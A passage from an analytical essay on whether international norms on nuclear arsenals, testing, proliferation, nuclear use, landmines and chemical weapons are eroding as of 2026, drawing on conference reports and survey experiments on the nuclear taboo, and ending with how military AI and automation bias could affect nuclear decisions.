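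The old limits may still hold in practice. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia offered to respect them for one more year and, at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), joined China in urging Washington to consider the offer. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), gives an estimate of 12,241 nuclear weapons worldwide, more than 90 percent of them Russian or American. That figure dates from 2025, so it is a baseline for later counts and cannot show whether either country has loaded more warheads onto its missiles since February.

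Spending on nuclear arsenals is rising, but the rise began before New START expired. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put spending at $118.8 billion in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before (cited in Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Governments may have been preparing for the end of the treaty or carrying out modernisation plans they would have pursued anyway.

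The norm that the nuclear powers should limit their arsenals by agreement has eroded more than the limits themselves. No government openly defends an arms race. The United States says it wants talks that include China. China replies that the country with the largest arsenal has a special responsibility and is trying to shift it onto others. The two are still arguing about how the norm applies, and each has a case, but no negotiations are under way.

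In May 2026 the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) forced the conference president to remove language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations. Article VI of the treaty already obliges them to pursue such negotiations in good faith, so refusing to repeat that commitment comes close to disputing that it is valid.

### The moratorium on nuclear tests

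The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia has withdrawn its ratification. *House of Cards?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the withdrawal as a sign of pressure on nuclear norms.

Every nuclear power except North Korea has still observed the ban on nuclear testing. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have kept a moratorium since 1996, and India and Pakistan have done so since 1998. North Korea announced six tests between 2006 and 2017. It never joined the test-ban treaty, yet governments widely condemned its tests, and Tannenwald concludes from this that the norm is broader than the law.

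The strain has grown since she wrote. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) recounts that the United States has threatened to resume testing and has accused both Russia and China of conducting tests. At the NPT conference, an American official repeated an allegation that China had carried out a prohibited test in 2020. China's delegate said that his country honours its moratorium and warned others against testing. This is a fairly healthy dispute, because both sides treat a test as wrong.

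The same conference provided other evidence for the norm. American diplomats tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft outcome document, but most other states insisted on keeping it. On 21 May the United States joined Britain and France in endorsing better detection of tests of any size, so that the nuclear powers keep to the treaty's standard of no explosive yield. The United States evidently objects more to the treaty than to the norm.

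It is uncertain how well the norm against nuclear testing would survive if military planners thought they really needed to test. A state that accuses another of testing can use the accusation to prepare the way for its own test. The moratorium also restricts the most advanced nuclear powers less than it seems, because they can maintain their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. The Loop's *Nuclear norms under pressure* argues that an open test by an established nuclear power would weaken other norms as well and could lead to new arms races or even nuclear use. That is plausible, but no established nuclear power has openly tested since the 1990s, so recent experience can't confirm it.

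### The third failed NPT conference

The 191 parties to the NPT normally review it every five years. Their conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

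The main obstacle in 2026 was a clause stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision, so no government had to block it formally.

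Agreement was close. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account of the last day, Elbahtimy (2026) writes that the differences had shrunk to a few issues. Only the paragraph on Iran was still in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

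However, delegates got that close partly by deleting what they disagreed about. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight, and the final version no longer had passages on a successor to New START, not using nuclear weapons first, North Korea's weapons, or keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Chatham House thinks another dispute might have blocked the text even without the one over Iran. Elbahtimy noticed that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the document passed. An attempt to save only the section on improving future reviews also failed, after Russia and China objected to separating it from the rest.

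The failure is weaker evidence about the norm against new nuclear-armed states. Such conferences work by consensus, so any one of 191 governments can block a final document, and the lack of one is a poor measure of how many governments still support the treaty. The delegates' arguments are more informative. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty. Iran denied having been close to a weapon and accused the nuclear powers of violating their duty to disarm. Neither claimed that Iran had a right to the bomb. They disagreed about how the treaty applied, and each used it to accuse the other.

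States have observed the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons even better. Far fewer states have them than analysts in the 1960s thought possible, and the newest nuclear-armed state, North Korea, first tested a weapon in 2006. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters after the conference that the treaty's legal obligations still apply.

Elbahtimy finds that kind of reassurance misguided. He argues that treaties depend on political authority and that three failures in a row show the parties no longer agree even on the treaty's basic principles. A comparison with 1985 gives his warning some support. Nuclear arsenals were then almost at their Cold War peak, and Israel had destroyed a reactor in Iraq that was under international inspection, yet the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus at that year's conference. Conditions in 2026 were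 also bad, but the great powers were much less willing to keep their quarrels from affecting the treaty.

A few governments have also begun to reconsider their nuclear policies. *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?* (Hultman, Andersson Sundén and Norris, 2026) mentions Finland's plan to drop its ban on hosting nuclear weapons and German discussions with France about a shared nuclear umbrella. States that host an ally's weapons regard hosting as compatible with the NPT. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, has remarked that Poland might consider its own nuclear weapons, which challenges the norm directly because acquiring them would violate the treaty.

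Hultman and colleagues also point to research showing that states protected by an ally are much less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Some states may therefore have stayed non-nuclear mainly because the United States protected them. In that case, the good record of observance overstates the norm's strength, and doubts about American protection will test it.

Resentment could also do damage. Tannenwald describes the NPT as a system of double standards, in which the nuclear powers keep their weapons indefinitely and their friends outside the treaty get special treatment. If Zimmermann and colleagues are right that a sense of unfairness turns governments against a norm itself, the nuclear powers' behaviour in New York was reckless as well as disappointing.

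### The nuclear ban treaty

Many governments without nuclear weapons now put their hopes in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and bans them outright for its members. Its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty's members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, including one to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports.

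This consensus was much easier to reach than one at the NPT conference, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban and so no member had to give up a nuclear weapon. Karim reports that Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of Hiroshima, criticised the Japanese government for staying away. Finnemore and Sikkink stressed that some states are critical to a norm because it cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a ban on nuclear weapons, the critical states are the nine nuclear-armed ones.

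The ban treaty is good evidence that a norm against possessing nuclear weapons is forming among states that have none, but it does not replace the lost limits on American and Russian arsenals. Its members are also trying to discredit deterrence, which Tannenwald counts, along with non-use and non-proliferation, as one of the three norms on which nuclear restraint has rested since the 1960s.

### Attacks on nuclear sites

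The dispute that stopped the NPT conference was about another norm, that states should not attack nuclear facilities monitored by international inspectors. This norm was never very firm, as Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor shows. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. At the NPT conference, Iran and some other states said attacks on monitored facilities broke international law and basic principles of nuclear safety. Experts working under UN procedures had already condemned the 2025 attacks as a violation.

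The United States did not deny the attacks. It argued in New York that Iran must never be allowed a nuclear weapon, which makes the attacks look like enforcement of the norm against new nuclear-armed states. Tannenwald would call this a conflict between norms, where states cannot fully respect one without giving way on another. It does not fit neatly into Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's scheme, because a government can accept that a rule is valid and covers the case, yet claim that something more important overrides it. In practice, this affects the rule much as a broad exception would, because any government that suspects a rival of building a bomb could make the same claim.

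The collective reaction was weak. The final NPT draft contained general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, but the conference president had dropped the condemnation of the strikes on Iran. He had also dropped the safety principles that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drew up for the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected. Since 2022, three nuclear-armed states have attacked or seized another country's nuclear facilities, and the NPT's members could not agree to criticise any of them by name.

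The attacks may also have weakened inspections, which help sustain the norm against new nuclear-armed states. Arete News reports that the IAEA says it has lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, meaning it can no longer confirm where all of it is, and that Iran says the war made inspections impossible. Damage to the facilities may have delayed a bomb, but the length of any delay is now harder to determine.

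### Landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons

Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. The five are a small share of the landmine treaty's more than 160 members, but all border Russia and have more reason than most to fear a land war.

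All of them gave the security situation as their main reason. Their argument is about whether the bans are valid, although it sounds like one about whether they apply outside peaceful times. Governments wrote these bans for wartime, when armies lay mines and drop cluster bombs, so an exception for countries that fear invasion removes most of what the norms require.

The landmine withdrawals fit part of what Panke and Petersohn would expect. Europe's security changed abruptly when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The ban is precise, so a government that wanted mines could not reinterpret the treaty and had to leave it. But the five states that left were not strong enough to abolish the norm for everyone else, and most members have stayed.

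An open withdrawal is more honest than secret use, but it may harm the norm more because it shows other states that they can leave too, whereas a state that cheats still has to hide it. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross have both warned that abandoning the treaties endangers civilians. Hultman and colleagues stress that such withdrawals are still rare. No state has formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war.

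Treaty membership is a poor guide to whether the norm against chemical weapons is holding, though. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has found evidence of repeated use of riot control agents in the war in Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use these agents, which include tear gas, but forbids them as a method of warfare. Dutch and German intelligence agencies also claim that Russia is using an increasingly wide range of chemical weapons, which Russia denies. Before that, both government and opposition forces repeatedly used chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war.

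The denial suggests that the ban is still widely accepted, but it is weakly enforced. Wan says that neither the UN Security Council nor the Organisation has been able to hold anyone to account promptly, and blames years of deadlock among the Council's permanent members. If unpunished violations start the erosion of norms, as Panke and Petersohn argue, then the chemical weapons ban is in more danger than its membership suggests. The evidence from Ukraine needs some care, because tear gas is much less lethal than the nerve agents used in Syria, and the claim about a wider range of weapons comes from the intelligence services of countries that support Ukraine.

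### A verdict for each norm

A norm's decline counts as erosion only if it lasts, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to tell whether their effects will. In the table below, "eroding" therefore means that a norm has lost acceptance or observance but could still recover.

| Norm | Verdict | Deciding evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting nuclear arsenals by agreement | Eroded | A long decline, no limits since February 2026 and no negotiations | New talks, or a joint promise to keep the old limits |
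| No new nuclear-armed states | Holding, under strain | No newcomer since North Korea, and Iran claims no right to a weapon | Another state building a weapon at little cost to itself |
| No nuclear test explosions | Holding, but exposed | Only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 | An open test by an established nuclear power |
| No nuclear weapons for anyone | Forming | Support only from states without the weapons | A nuclear-armed state joining the ban treaty |
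| No attacks on monitored nuclear sites | Eroding, from a weak start | Open attacks and no joint condemnation | Governments jointly condemning the attacks |
| No anti-personnel landmines | Eroding on Russia's borders, holding among most members | Five withdrawals, for a reason many states could give | Withdrawals in other regions, or a return by the five |
| No cluster munitions | Holding among members | Only one withdrawal | Several more withdrawals |
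| No chemical weapons | Accepted, but eroding in practice | Repeated use, denial and little punishment | Effective punishment, or a state openly defending its use |

Simply counting these verdicts would be misleading, because some norms affect the risk of global catastrophe much more than others. Landmines and tear gas do terrible harm, but on a far smaller scale than the death of a tenth of humanity. The norm of limiting nuclear arsenals has eroded the most, and it also most directly affects how large a nuclear war could become. That makes premise (2) more serious than the mixed results suggest.

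The results give less support to the idea that norms collapse together. CSIS warns that the norms against the spread, use and testing of nuclear weapons are so closely connected that weakening one could weaken the others in a cascade. So far, arms control has collapsed but the test moratorium has held, though a cascade might take longer. For now, "weak norms" covers several conditions that can change separately, and a model that treats them as a single common cause will overestimate how often the resulting dangers coincide.

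## Whether norms or fear of retaliation prevent nuclear use

In the first seventy years of the nuclear age, states built about 125,000 nuclear warheads and used two of them in war, both in August 1945. The table above omits the norm against using them because states have never broken it. That record is weak evidence that the norm restrains states, because deterrence alone could have produced it. If deterrence did, premise (1) would fail for the norm that matters most.

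The evidence suggests that norms and fear of retaliation both help prevent nuclear use. The norm against use restrains leaders mainly because they expect other countries to turn against a government that breaks it. It matters most when the victim cannot retaliate.

### The case for a taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald popularised the idea of a **nuclear taboo** in a 1999 article. The taboo is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is illegitimate in itself, apart from any fear of retaliation. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the taboo and deterrence lead to the same prediction, that neither side will use them. When only one side has them, only the taboo, of the two, gives that side a reason to hold back.

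Tannenwald's best evidence is therefore how the United States behaved towards opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. It fought the Vietcong for years, and lost, without using a nuclear weapon. She argues that the taboo works through leaders' consciences, domestic opinion and world opinion.

Most of the historical evidence concerns world opinion, and much of it appears in Schwartz (2024), *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, although Schwartz doubts that a taboo exists. President Truman was reluctant to use nuclear weapons in Korea because he feared how other states, especially allies, would react. In 1954, when the French were losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, a senior State Department official expected American nuclear strikes to cause an outcry in parliaments across the free world. Later, during the Vietnam War, a report for the US government predicted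 that almost all of Asia would condemn nuclear use and that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. According to the historian Matthew Jones, American officials also worried about seeming racist if they used the bomb on Asians again.

These officials mostly worried that a nuclear strike would harm American interests, and few of them said it would be wrong. But it would have harmed those interests only because people in other countries thought it was wrong, so a norm can restrain a leader who does not personally believe in it. The State Department even tried to make foreigners more favourable to nuclear weapons, which suggests that their disapproval did matter to American interests.

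The cases also do not clearly separate norms from fear of retaliation. North Korea and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union backed both, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so American leaders could reasonably fear a wider war. Schwartz also cites Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who said that a nuclear response to a new Soviet blockade of Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". That example does not test the taboo, because the Soviet Union could have retaliated and deterrence explains his caution just as well.

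Part of the dispute is about what "taboo" means. Schwartz takes it to mean that leaders find nuclear use too abhorrent to consider. By that standard, there has never been a taboo. The Eisenhower administration seriously considered atomic strikes, and President Kennedy's advisers briefed him on a nuclear first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961, as Bunn (2026) recalls in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. But leaders can consider an option and reject it because of a norm. The argument about combined risk requires only that the norm make nuclear use noticeably less likely.

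### Rival explanations

Deterrence is the main alternative to norms as an explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used. Another is that they have rarely been the best weapon for a military task. The same Vietnam report found that using them there would bring no decisive military advantage. A third explanation, which the political scientist T. V. Paul developed, is a **tradition of non-use**. Leaders hold back out of prudence because they care about their country's reputation and do not want to set a precedent that others might follow. This tradition is weaker than a taboo, and a leader who is desperate enough may break it.

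| Explanation | Why leaders hold back | When the opponent cannot retaliate | When a nuclear strike would clearly work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | They think use is wrong, or expect others to think so | They still hold back | They still hold back |
| Tradition of non-use | They fear for their reputation and dislike the precedent | They usually hold back | They may give way if the stakes are very high |
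| Deterrence | They fear retaliation | They have no reason to hold back | They weigh the gain against the retaliation |
| Military usefulness | Other weapons do the job well enough | It depends on the target | They use it |

The taboo and the tradition are both norms and are hard for an outside observer to tell apart. Several explanations could also be true at once. Woolf, for instance, treats deterrence and restraint as parts of one system that reduces the risk of nuclear use between the nuclear powers.

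The current war with Iran is a case of restraint towards a state that cannot retaliate. Bunn thinks that the 2025 strikes greatly reduced Iran's nuclear capabilities but that the war of 2026 has not. It is unclear whether Iran still has other deeply buried sites, which are among the few targets for which a nuclear bomb has a real advantage over a conventional one. Neither the United States nor Israel has used a nuclear bomb. This fits a norm against nuclear use better than it fits deterrence, but it is weak evidence, because nobody can bomb a site they have not found, and Iran did not threaten the survival of the United States.

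### What the survey experiments found

Since 2013, researchers have tested the norm against nuclear use by asking ordinary people about invented crises. In these survey experiments, randomly assigned groups read slightly different versions of the same story. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers attribute the difference to the change in the story.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found in *Atomic Aversion* that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that willingness to use them rose dramatically when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. In one version of the survey, respondents read that an American nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda bomb laboratory in Syria had killed 1,000 people. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against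 the United States or its allies. Their reasoning is closer to Paul's prudent tradition than to a taboo.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, made the choice much harsher and modelled it on Truman's decision in 1945. In their story, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president must either send troops to march on Tehran, in which 20,000 Americans would die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. In July 2015 they surveyed a representative sample of 780 American adults, each of whom read one of three versions. The bombing would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians with a nuclear weapon, or 100,000 with conventional bombs.

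About 60 percent of respondents approved of the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million, but their preferences did change with the death toll. *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that a majority preferred the strike to continuing the ground war when it killed 100,000 people, while 52.3 percent preferred the ground war when the strike killed 2 million. Respondents who opposed the air strikes mostly thought them unethical, but they judged nuclear and conventional strikes about equally harshly when the death toll was the same. If they had held a strong taboo against nuclear weapons as such, they should have judged the nuclear strike more harshly.

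Many people also changed their minds when offered a diplomatic settlement that would leave Iran's supreme leader in place without political power. About as many chose the settlement as chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people.

Schwartz repeated the scenario in 2021 with about 900 Americans. He found that 53.7 percent would approve of an American strike killing 100,000 civilians, but only 40.1 percent preferred it to the ground war and about a third preferred it to bringing the troops home. About 43 percent thought the strike ethical.

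The newest experiment varies the number of soldiers at risk. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans in September and October 2024, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Each person read one of fourteen versions of the Iran story. When the story mentioned no American deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Support rose steadily with projected American deaths, reaching 50 percent at 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million Iranians, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent.

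More than a fifth of respondents would have killed at least 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers. Slovic and his co-authors explain this by "psychic numbing", the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. They argue that the steady rise in support counts against a taboo. The rise does rule out an absolute taboo, but at least half of the respondents rejected the nuclear strike even when they were told that it would work and would save 40,000 Americans.

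Answers depended on attitudes that have little to do with strategy. Slovic and his colleagues scored how punitive each respondent was using eight questions on topics such as the death penalty, abortion and belief in Hell. The most punitive group was almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as the least punitive. Republicans supported a strike more often than Democrats, but most of that difference disappeared among equally punitive respondents.

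The options people saw also affected their answers. Those who first saw only the bomb that would kill 2 million became more willing to use nuclear weapons when the researchers added one that would kill 100,000, because the second bomb looked mild by comparison. Such a shift would be dangerous in a real crisis, since advisers often present a president with a range of options.

### Has the public norm eroded?

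The surveys offer little evidence that the public's aversion is weakening. In 2015 a majority of Americans preferred the strike on Iran that would kill 100,000 people to save 20,000 troops. In 2021 the figure was 40.1 percent, and in 2024 support reached half only when twice as many troops were at risk. Schwartz suggests that the norm may have strengthened somewhat. The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited people differently, and Slovic's team used paid volunteers from an online panel.

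Opinion about the original bombings has moved the same way. Polls cited in CISAC's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* show approval falling from 85 percent in 1945 to 57 percent in 2005 and 46 percent in 2015. Sagan and Valentino suspected that such polls understate public support for nuclear use because they do not make respondents choose between the lives of Japanese civilians and American soldiers. That is a good reason not to rely on the level of approval, but it does not explain the decline.

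### Other countries

Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found broadly similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. Schwartz tested more than 650 people in India and again found high approval of a nuclear strike, this time on a terrorist group's atomic weapons laboratory.

Other surveys are more reassuring. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO over the Baltic states. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after a nuclear threat. Schwartz rightly objects that these were easy tests of the norm, because Russia, North Korea and NATO could all retaliate and respondents may have opposed nuclear use out of fear.

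Schwartz added a new variable, the country that uses the bomb. In his version of the terrorist story, the strike destroys the laboratory and accidentally kills 1,000 civilians. Among about 800 Americans, 53.8 percent approved when the United States carried out the strike and 54.3 percent when France did. Approval was about 14 points lower for a Russian strike and 10 points lower for a Pakistani one. In another experiment, Americans also approved less of a Russian strike with conventional weapons, so their reaction may reflect distrust of Russia more than aversion to nuclear weapons.

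If allies' citizens would accept a nuclear strike so readily, Truman and Dulles may have overestimated the backlash. That finding is more worrying than the approval ratings at home, because the historical evidence for the norm relies heavily on leaders' fear of foreign opinion. However, a strike that accidentally kills 1,000 people while destroying a terrorist bomb factory is about as easy to forgive as a nuclear strike could be, so it is a poor guide to how the French would react if the United States destroyed a city.

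### What the public's answers reveal about leaders

Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime. The surveys support this fairly well, at least for the United States. If a leader could persuade people that a strike would save many soldiers, perhaps half would accept it, and more might rally to the government once it had acted.

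Inferring that leaders would want to strike is a much bigger step. Schwartz cites an analysis by Joshua Kertzer of 162 pairs of experimental results, in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. So if higher troop losses make the public more willing to use nuclear weapons, they probably have the same effect on officials. But two groups can move in the same direction from very different starting points, so Kertzer's result does not show that leaders are as willing as the public to bomb an Iranian city.

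Research on officials suggests that they are more cautious. Reid Pauly studied once-secret American wargames and found that some of the officials and officers who played rejected nuclear weapons because they expected the world to be revolted. Debak Das interviewed Indian policymakers about the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan and found that they had worried a great deal about international reactions. Wargame players know that they are in a game, and interviewees may flatter themselves, but both groups at least had some experience of the decisions involved.

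The survey scenarios also remove most of what makes a real decision hard. Respondents are told in advance that the bomb will end the war, whereas a president would have to rely on intelligence that might be wrong and would be responsible for what happened afterwards. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes, so they built an experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) grant that the survey evidence is impressive, if contested, but think the theory behind it is too flawed to explain past restraint or predict whether restraint will last.

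Their criticism is fair to the extent that an international norm includes not only private opinions but also what governments expect of one another, which asking individuals about Iran cannot measure. The surveys are most useful for disproving the idea that voters can be counted on to stop a nuclear strike.

Sukin and Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, argue that the credibility of a nuclear threat depends on who leads a country and, especially in democracies, on what the public thinks. Restraint probably depends on both too. An autocrat who controls the news has less reason to worry about voters, so restraint would depend more on conscience, foreign opinion and fear of retaliation.

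### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the hardest recent case. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and belonged to no nuclear alliance. Bunn lists an attack on such a country as one way a leader might come to use nuclear weapons deliberately.

Within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. In September, while Ukraine was recapturing territory, he said Russia would use all available means to defend itself and that he was not bluffing. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014.

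The 50 percent estimate applied only if Ukraine threatened Crimea, so it was not the overall chance of nuclear use in 2022. If the chance of such a threat had been 20 percent, for example, the chance of nuclear use by this route would have been 10 percent. Ukrainian ground forces never reached Crimea, so the estimate was never tested. It does show that American analysts, with access to secret intelligence, did not expect either the norm or the fear of retaliation to reliably prevent nuclear use.

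Several governments tried to dissuade Putin from using nuclear weapons. The United States warned of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia without publicly saying what they would be. In October, India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. In early November, China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed both their use and threats to use them. Later that month, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared both "inadmissible". Russian troops retreated from the city of Kherson that month, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

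Supporters of deterrence can point to the American warning. Ukraine could not retaliate, but the United States could have attacked Russian forces with conventional weapons, and that fight might have turned nuclear. The criticism from China and India, which threatened no military action, supports the case for the norm. Russia relied on both to buy its oil, and losing their support would have hurt it badly. Truman and Dulles had worried about a similar loss of support, but in this case the critics were Russia's partners.

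Even the Chinese and Indian warnings do not establish whether norms or fear of retaliation prevented nuclear use. China had selfish reasons to object, since a Russian strike might have persuaded Japan or South Korea to build their own bombs. Putin gave another explanation in October 2022, when he said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. He had an obvious interest in sounding reasonable, but he may have been right, because Ukrainian troops were spread out and the fallout could have reached land that Russia claimed. Choosing between these explanations would require records of what Putin and his advisers said to one another, and even those might show that several considerations mattered.

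The crisis did some damage to the norm against nuclear use but also produced a strong defence of it, judged by the test of justification and reaction used for other norms. Sukin and Seitz note that Russian leaders have made nuclear threats frequently. Routine threats can make use seem more normal, and when a threat frightens opponents into holding back, other governments learn to try the same. But Russia never claimed a general right to use nuclear weapons at will, and two of its most important partners objected publicly. No one has defended the norm against chemical weapons as effectively in the same war.

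### How much risk a weaker taboo would add

The norm probably matters least in a false alarm. A leader who believes enemy missiles are on their way sees a launch as retaliation, which the norm against first use does not forbid. The norm may also matter little to a government that expects to be destroyed within days, since people that afraid follow few norms. Better warning systems and more time to decide would help more in these cases than a stronger taboo.

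A weaker norm would matter most when a nuclear power is losing, or winning too slowly, against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Nuclear retaliation is then unlikely, and the surveys suggest that many voters would accept a nuclear strike. The decision would depend on the leader's conscience, the military value of the strike and the expected reaction abroad. If China and India had been indifferent to Russia's nuclear threats in 2022, the expected reaction abroad would have been a much weaker restraint.

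Limited use in a war between nuclear powers falls between these extremes. Bunn describes a leader who believes that a small nuclear strike could prevent a devastating defeat and that the enemy would be too frightened to retaliate in full. Deterrence is weaker here than it looks because it depends on the enemy's willingness to risk its own cities by retaliating. The norm helps by making third countries more likely to punish the attacker even if the victim held back.

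Suppose, for illustration, that attacks on countries that cannot retaliate account for 20 percent of the risk of nuclear use, and confrontations between nuclear powers account for the other 80 percent. Suppose also that a weaker taboo doubles the first risk but raises the second by only 10 percent, because leaders still fear retaliation. The total risk would then rise by 28 percent.

The risk of a global catastrophe rises less. If 2 percent of nuclear attacks on defenceless countries grow into a catastrophe, and 20 percent of nuclear strikes between nuclear powers do, the risk goes up by about 12 percent. Four-fifths of that increase comes from the small rise in the likelihood of strikes between nuclear powers. So a weaker taboo could make a nuclear attack on a defenceless country much more likely without raising the risk of a global catastrophe as much, unless it also makes leaders bolder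 towards opponents who can retaliate. Whether it would is the crucial unknown, and we cannot tell from the surveys or from Ukraine.

The example also leaves out how a first use would affect the norm. Opponents of nuclear use in the 2013 experiment feared that one strike would lead to others. If a government used a nuclear weapon, won its war and kept its trading partners, every other nuclear power would learn that the consequences were bearable. If it lost its allies and its markets, the norm might become stronger, as condemnation has helped to preserve the ban on testing. Other governments' reactions in the weeks after a first strike could therefore affect later risk more than any gradual weakening of the norm before it.

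## AI in military decisions, and the rule of human control

The norm against nuclear use does little to restrain a leader who wrongly believes that enemy missiles are on their way. AI could make that mistake more or less likely, because militaries increasingly use it to sort warnings, find targets and suggest responses. Several nuclear-armed states have said that a human will always decide whether to launch. That promise is useful, but most of the danger remains, because a person could still decide too fast or on false information.

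Premise (3) is that AI adds danger where norms are weak. This is true of targeting in conventional war, where the United States has cut back the checks that protect civilians. It is only partly true of nuclear weapons, because some of the dangers AI adds there would be almost as great under strong norms.

### How AI could raise nuclear danger without launching anything

US nuclear forces already use AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret huge amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A growing number of studies examine the risks, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). These include miscalculation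 by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of the pauses in which people can stop a conflict from escalating.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and sensors, analysts and commanders use up part of that time before a leader hears of it. If software did their work in two minutes instead of ten, the leader would have eight more minutes to think. But AI speeds up the attacker as well. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects it to shorten the time for human judgement, because the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to process information faster. A government that fears its opponent will act first may use the saved minutes to act sooner. The evidence that AI saves time comes from conventional war, and nobody has shown publicly that it has shortened a nuclear decision. The Maven Smart System,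 the Pentagon's main targeting software, condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Speed matters more if leaders trust the machine too much. **Automation bias** is the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable. A modern system would usually be right, which would make it harder for someone in Petrov's position to overrule it when it was wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war, and gives this as a reason why governments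 won't hand the decision to a machine. It probably is one, but it also means that a machine's advice would be least tested in a nuclear war, where it would matter most.

Advice can also mislead by leaving options out. Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will get machine-generated lists of responses that omit more creative ways out of a crisis. The survey by Slovic and colleagues partly supports this fear, because adding a milder nuclear option made people more willing to use nuclear weapons. Software that drafts a president's options could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

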